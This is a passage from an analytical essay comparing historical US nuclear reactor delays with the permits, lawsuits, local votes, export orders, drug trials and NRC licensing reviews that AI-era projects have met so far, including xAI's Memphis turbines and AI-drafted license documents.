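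Many technologies also face fewer formal barriers than reactors do. An American robot factory has to meet building, environmental and workplace rules, but no federal agency has to license its design before construction and then license it again before it opens. Software usually needs even less permission. These barriers may grow once a technology becomes important or frightening. Reactors, for example, faced far less written guidance in 1970 than at the end of the decade.

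A company can also run its experiments or build its factories where the rules are lighter, whereas a utility that supplied Ohio could not easily put its reactor in South Korea. Moving helps less when the product itself needs approval. A drug company that runs its trials abroad still needs FDA approval to sell the drug in the United States.

Projects that don't relocate could use AI to comply with the rules from the start. An AI system could check a reactor design against thousands of codes, finish the drawings before crews poured concrete, and answer the regulator's several hundred questions in days. That would address one of the best-documented causes of delay, from South Texas in the 1970s to Vogtle in the 2010s, but it would help less with rules introduced later.

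Opponents would have AI too. The cost of lawyers and experts limited some intervenors in the 1970s. If AI makes legal and expert help cheap, opponents could raise more objections and argue them better. Agencies would then need AI of their own to keep hearings from getting longer.

### A reactor built under wartime authority

The United States once built a reactor with almost none of these delays. During World War II, the Army hired the chemical company DuPont to build the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. The Department of Energy (2020) says construction took 11 months, but other accounts use different start dates. The Hanford Site's *B Reactor* and the National Park Service's *Hanford and the B Reactor* both give October 1943, while the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives June 7. An older Hanford page, also called *B Reactor*,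 gives a construction time of 13 months, which fits the August groundbreaking in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford, WA*.

| Starting point | Months to first operation in late September 1944 |
|---|---|
| Army approves the site, January 16, 1943 | 20 |
| Earliest date for the start of construction, June 7, 1943 | Almost 16 |
| Groundbreaking for the cooling-water plant, August 27, 1943 | 13 |
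| Usual official start, October 1943 | 11 to 12 |
| Work begins on the reactor itself, February 1944 | 7 to 8 |

The reactor did not reach full power until February 1945, but that was still only about 25 months after site approval. A typical reactor of the late 1970s took eleven years to go from site selection to commercial operation.

The government was the paying customer and needed no licensing board's approval. It gave most residents 90 days to leave their homes. Many landowners sued for more money, and the Army settled out of court because it cared more about time than cost. The Wanapum people lost access to their home on the Columbia River. Wartime authority therefore saved time partly by imposing losses on people who had little power to refuse.

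Designers were still drawing the reactor while crews built it, and workers sometimes followed handwritten notes and sketches. Unfinished designs caused long delays in the 1970s but apparently much less trouble on this reactor. One likely reason is that the engineers could change a drawing without seeking a regulator's approval or documenting every alteration for a later license.

Wartime authority could not remove every obstacle. In the summer of 1943, a shortage of workers and missing blueprints forced DuPont to stop work on the plants that would extract the plutonium. The reactor also ran into trouble. Hours after it first ran at significant power, the chain reaction began to die away because the fuel was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Operators could overcome the xenon by using the many extra fuel tubes DuPont had built in, which some of the scientists had thought excessively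 cautious. Without those tubes, the fast schedule would probably have produced a reactor that needed major changes.

The B Reactor is good evidence that a determined government can remove institutional delay. But its construction time is a poor guide to how fast anyone could build a modern power plant, because the reactor was designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat, less than a tenth of what a large power reactor produces, and had no turbine or containment building. Few AI-led projects are likely to have government support as strong as the United States gave the atomic bomb project.

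### Removing the delays one at a time

Ehrlich's breakdown of construction delays for the CBO gives a rough idea of how much time a less extreme change could save. The table starts from his average slippage of 26 months and subtracts the delay from each cause in turn.

| Delays removed | Average slippage left (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Weak demand and financing | 14 |
| Government delays as well | 9 |
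| Project management, labor and materials as well | 2 |

An AI-led project might avoid the first 12 months of delay without overcoming any regulatory obstacle. Utilities postponed nuclear plants when demand and capital fell short, but a company or government that urgently wants a project and has the cash has no such reason to wait. This part of the nuclear delay doesn't apply to AI while investment is booming, but it could if investors lost confidence partway through construction.

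The next five months of delay are harder to avoid because most of them came from courts and voters. An exemption from the NRC alone would therefore have left about 12 months of slippage. To avoid the rest of the government delay, a developer would need a change in the law, a different location or emergency powers.

This subtraction is only approximate, because some delays overlapped and most of the reactors were still far from finished.

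A larger omission is the planned construction time, which Ehrlich did not count as delay. Owners who began reactors in 1972–73 planned on about 65 months. Adding 26 months of delay gives 91 months. Without the delays from demand, financing and government, the total would be 74 months, less than a fifth shorter. To build the same plant in two years, AI would also have to shorten the planned 65 months, and Ehrlich's figures can't show whether that is possible.

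Forecasts about AI have a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to build. Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating the time or resources they would need to build it. It knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labor could double in weeks.

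It will be hard to judge how much institutional delay matters until people make more such estimates. If a technology would take twenty years to develop for physical reasons, a two-year permit review would hardly matter. But if Binder is right about solar power, a two-year review would take far longer than the construction.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about who would want a given project. Amodei and Leicht are considering technologies that work but lack enough political support. Reactors were in that position by the late 1970s, when even the utilities that had ordered them often wanted to delay or cancel them. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that governments will want AI as they have wanted weapons. Both could be right about different projects. A government racing a military rival may well remove obstacles to a drone factory but leave a new drug or a power line to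 the usual process, and a project can also lose support during construction.

The sides also disagree about whether developers could move or hide their work. Hiding the most advanced AI work looks difficult at first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China, notes that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that AI's large physical footprint makes early regulation easier, but they expect this to change as software improves. They cite estimates from computer vision that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, it would fall to between one-eighth and one-fortieth of the original amount in four years. Regulators would then have to watch many more, much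 smaller sites to enforce the same limit.

Power stations, mines and chip factories are harder to shrink with better software. They need land, water, roads and neighbors who will tolerate them, and every local authority involved gets a chance to object. AI might find designs that avoid some of these needs, for example by replacing one large plant with many small factory-built machines. The history of American reactors is a more useful guide for products that still need a large fixed site than it is for software.

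## Permits, courts and grid connections in AI projects so far

By December 2026, AI developers had run into many of the institutions that once delayed reactors, including permit offices, courts, voters and federal agencies. The table sorts the main cases by whether the developer accepted the delay, shortened it or avoided it.

| Case | Time involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for gas turbines at a Memphis data center | 6 months from application to permit | Avoided, because the company ran turbines before it had the permit |
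| Local bans on data centers | No fixed end | Avoided if the developer can build elsewhere |
| Connections to the electricity grid | Varies by region | Accepted, or avoided with generators on site |
| Export order covering two Anthropic models | 19 days | Accepted |
| Final trial and approval of a drug found with AI | 3 to 4 years expected | Accepted |
| NRC reviews of new reactors | Up to 9 months less than planned | Shortened, though AI's share is unknown |

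People still direct all of these projects, so the cases are evidence of how institutions treat AI today, but only weak evidence of how projects led by far more capable systems would fare.

### Turbines before permits

Elon Musk's company xAI began building its first large data center, Colossus, in South Memphis, Tennessee, in the spring of 2024. In early September, Musk posted that the job had taken 122 days (Michigan Public, 2024). Comparable clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

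Part of the saving came from moving into a closed Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building. An engineer quoted in the blog post *I think it’s like for like carnivals* also credited a local exception for temporary site changes, the kind the engineer thought carnivals used.

The local utility expected xAI's site to need 150 megawatts at full capacity. To get power quickly, xAI ran part of the site on gas turbines without first applying for an air permit, according to Fortune (2025). Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. The company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines on the site in April, according to a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a party to the dispute. The county permitted 15 turbines in July, according to Floodlight's *'A different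 set of rules'*.

The permit took about six months, and the data center took four to build. If xAI had applied on the day construction began and waited for approval, a review of the same length would have delayed its turbine power by about two months. The energy-data firm Cleanview, cited by Scientific American, estimates that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 150 megawatts would bring in $250 million to $300 million in two months.

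Utilities had much less to lose from waiting than AI companies do. Based on Ehrlich's figure, delay during reactor construction cost less than $10,000 per megawatt per month, while a data center brings in $830,000 to $1 million in revenue per megawatt per month. Revenue isn't profit, and prices have risen several-fold since the 1970s, but the gap is large enough to explain why a company would risk a lawsuit to open sooner.

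xAI did much the same with its second Memphis site, Colossus 2. It put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different state agency issues the permits. In early 2026 that agency approved 41 turbines with a combined 1.2 gigawatts, but roughly 20 were already running, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI on April 14, 2026, accusing the company of trying to "outrun the Clean Air Act" by building power plants without mandatory permits (NAACP, 2026). The suit covers 27 turbines that the plaintiffs say xAI installed and ran between August and December 2025 (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*).

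In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case against xAI, arguing that shutting off the power for Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. The judge, Debra Brown, rejected the department's constitutional argument on October 19. On October 30 she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

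The department's intervention fits the argument that governments will remove obstacles to AI they see as a military asset. But the government could not simply waive the law, because Congress had given private citizens the right to enforce it. By the end of October, more than six months after the NAACP sued, the court had not decided whether xAI broke the law. If it rules against the company, it could order changes at a data center that is already in use, so xAI may have postponed part of the delay rather than avoided it.

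### Local votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers. Four others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts, which is a sixth of what the Memphis utility expected Colossus to need.

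Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution. They also worried about water, noise and how much land data centers use.

Nuclear power did much better at the polls in 1976, when voters in seven states rejected measures to restrict it. But those votes were statewide, while most of the 2026 measures probably reached the ballot because a town already had organized opponents. An October poll by Bowling Green State University is better evidence of wider opinion. It found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

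For now, these votes probably affect where companies build more than how soon. A developer that loses in Piqua can look for land in another county or state, and some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. A statewide ban in Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centers, would be harder to get around, particularly if neighboring states did the same.

### Grid connections

A large data center also has to wait for a utility to study whether its lines can carry the extra load, and often to build new lines and substations. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 listed grid connection delays among the limits on data center growth, along with shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark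 and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. The agency does not expect developers to build all of them.

It still projects that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centers will double their electricity use by 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the delays slow growth but don't stop it.

It is hard to tell how much of this delay is institutional. A project may be waiting for a manufacturer to build a transformer, for a utility with too few engineers to finish a study, or for its turn behind projects that will never be built. Better software could speed up the study, and new rules could remove those projects from the queue, but neither would shorten the wait for a transformer.

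Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site. xAI has committed to supplying 1.2 gigawatts of its own power as the main source for its supercomputer, and to doing the same for later data centers. As more companies do this, they compete more for the same turbines and electrical equipment. Each turbine may also need an air permit.

### An export order on two AI models

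Institutions can also act quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

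The government could move this fast because it used export controls, a power it already had. The order was also easy to carry out, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, though it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A government can therefore stop a centrally run model much faster than it can stop half-finished construction.

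Nineteen days is short compared with the reactor delays, and the order restricted access to finished models but did not ban work on new ones. But customers who had built products on the two models lost access to them with almost no warning. If AI systems come to direct factories or laboratories, a similar order could halt many projects at once, including some with all their own permits.

### A drug that must wait for its trial

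Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug it is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. On September 9, 2026, the company announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

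The trial will enroll 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and treat each of them for 52 weeks, according to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Neither the patients nor their doctors will know who gets the drug and who gets a placebo. The main measure is how much each patient's forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can blow out after a full breath, declines over the year.

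The year of treatment accounts for only a quarter to a third of the expected wait. The rest is for recruitment, analysis and the regulator's decision. Each hospital needs only about seven patients on average, so AI might save time by finding suitable patients sooner. It could also prepare the analysis and the application much faster. Even if all of that took no time, the company would still have to wait a year after the last patient enrolled.

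The company is running this trial to find out whether the benefit seen in its earlier Phase 2a study holds up in more patients and over a longer treatment. Doctors would want to know that even if the law did not require it, so the rules are only part of the reason for the year-long wait. A regulator could shorten the wait by accepting earlier results. An exemption from drug rules would remove it, but only by leaving patients to bear the risk of taking a less thoroughly tested drug.

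### AI-written license documents

Reactor licensing is a natural place to try AI because much of it is writing, checking and answering questions. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool from the company Everstar had turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page section of an NRC license application in one day, work that would typically take a team four to six weeks.

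This was a proof of concept for a generic gas-cooled reactor, and nobody submitted the document for a license. An expert reviewer judged the document to be about what one would expect of a first version, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The tool usefully found gaps in its source documents, but it sometimes failed to distinguish a safety limit, which a temperature or pressure must never pass, from an operating range, where it normally stays. An expert has to catch every such mistake, so the time spent checking should count against the weeks saved on drafting.

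Faster drafting also brings the application forward by less than the total time saved, because several teams can work on different chapters at once. Saving five weeks on each of ten chapters might bring it forward by only five weeks.

The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, questions in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) whether language models should write these documents at all. It also points out that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they plan to buy power from, which could weaken those firms' attention to safety. This conflict of interest is real, but it would exist even if people wrote the documents without AI.

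### Whether reviews became shorter

NRC reviews have become shorter. The agency's own page, NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, compares planned and actual times for safety reviews completed by December 2025.

| Review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Time saved | Resources saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | 33% | 11% |
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 | 14% | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 29% | 43% |
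| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 5% | 13% |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 | 8% | 8% |

AI probably had little to do with these results. At the time, the NRC still listed it as work in progress. Staff were using a chatbot to look up precedents and compare documents, and piloting another tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. The agency credits part of the improvement at Hermes 2 to reusing environmental information from Hermes 1. At Kemmerer, the review took a third less time than planned but used only 11 percent fewer resources, which suggests the staff did most of the planned work on a tighter schedule. The plan may also have been generous.

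Other savings in hours didn't come from AI either. In a memorandum on licensing, the NRC reported that matching the depth of each review to the risk had cut its estimates for two applications by 500 hours in total.

The NRC has been cautious about adopting AI. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in March 2026 that going too fast "would actually set us back", according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*. By June, Sall was saying that AI had begun to cut months off reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That may well be true, but the NRC was also changing its deadlines, fees and review methods in the same period. To isolate AI's effect, someone would have to compare similar applications reviewed with and without it.

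### A projection of what AI could save

Researchers at two national laboratories project that AI could cut a conventional 42-month design review to 21 months if the applicant and the NRC each used it internally (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*). The review would take 15 months if their AI systems could also query each other directly. People would still approve formal requests and make the final safety decisions.

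In a mock review of monitoring software for a test facility, two AI systems, one acting for the applicant and one for the regulator, settled two rounds of technical questions in under two minutes. A formal round at the NRC takes 60 to 90 days. In a second exchange, the applicant's system reported that test reports had not yet passed an independent quality check. Because the applicant's engineers still had to finish those reports, the regulator's system drafted a formal request, which a person would need to approve.

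The cost estimate is simple to reconstruct. It assumes 4,000 questions, an average of 89 hours of work on each and $250 an hour:

4,000 × 89 × $250 = $89 million

That is 356,000 hours of work. The figure of 4,000 questions comes from the review of NuScale's design, and NuScale spent about 2 million hours on its application. So the model covers less than a fifth of the labor on a project like NuScale's, and much of the rest would have gone into designing and analyzing the reactor. The shares of work that AI could take over are also the researchers' own estimates.

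Dave and colleagues argue that the exchange between the two organizations is the real bottleneck. But they project that AI used inside each organization would save 21 of the 27 months, and direct exchange the other six. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, a May 2026 presentation (Dave, 2026), shows a larger saving because it compares the 15 months with seven years instead of 42 months.

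The NRC has already completed reviews in close to 15 months without such a system, at Clinch River and Long Mott. The comparison is loose because those reviews were for construction permits, which require less finished design than the NuScale review did. But it suggests that deadlines and preparation can save much of the time that the researchers expect AI to save.

NuScale also redesigned the valves of its emergency cooling system during the review, so the company and its regulator had to redo work they had finished, as utilities and regulators did in the 1970s. AI could make this rework faster, but it could also make it more common if easier drafting leads companies to apply before their designs have settled.
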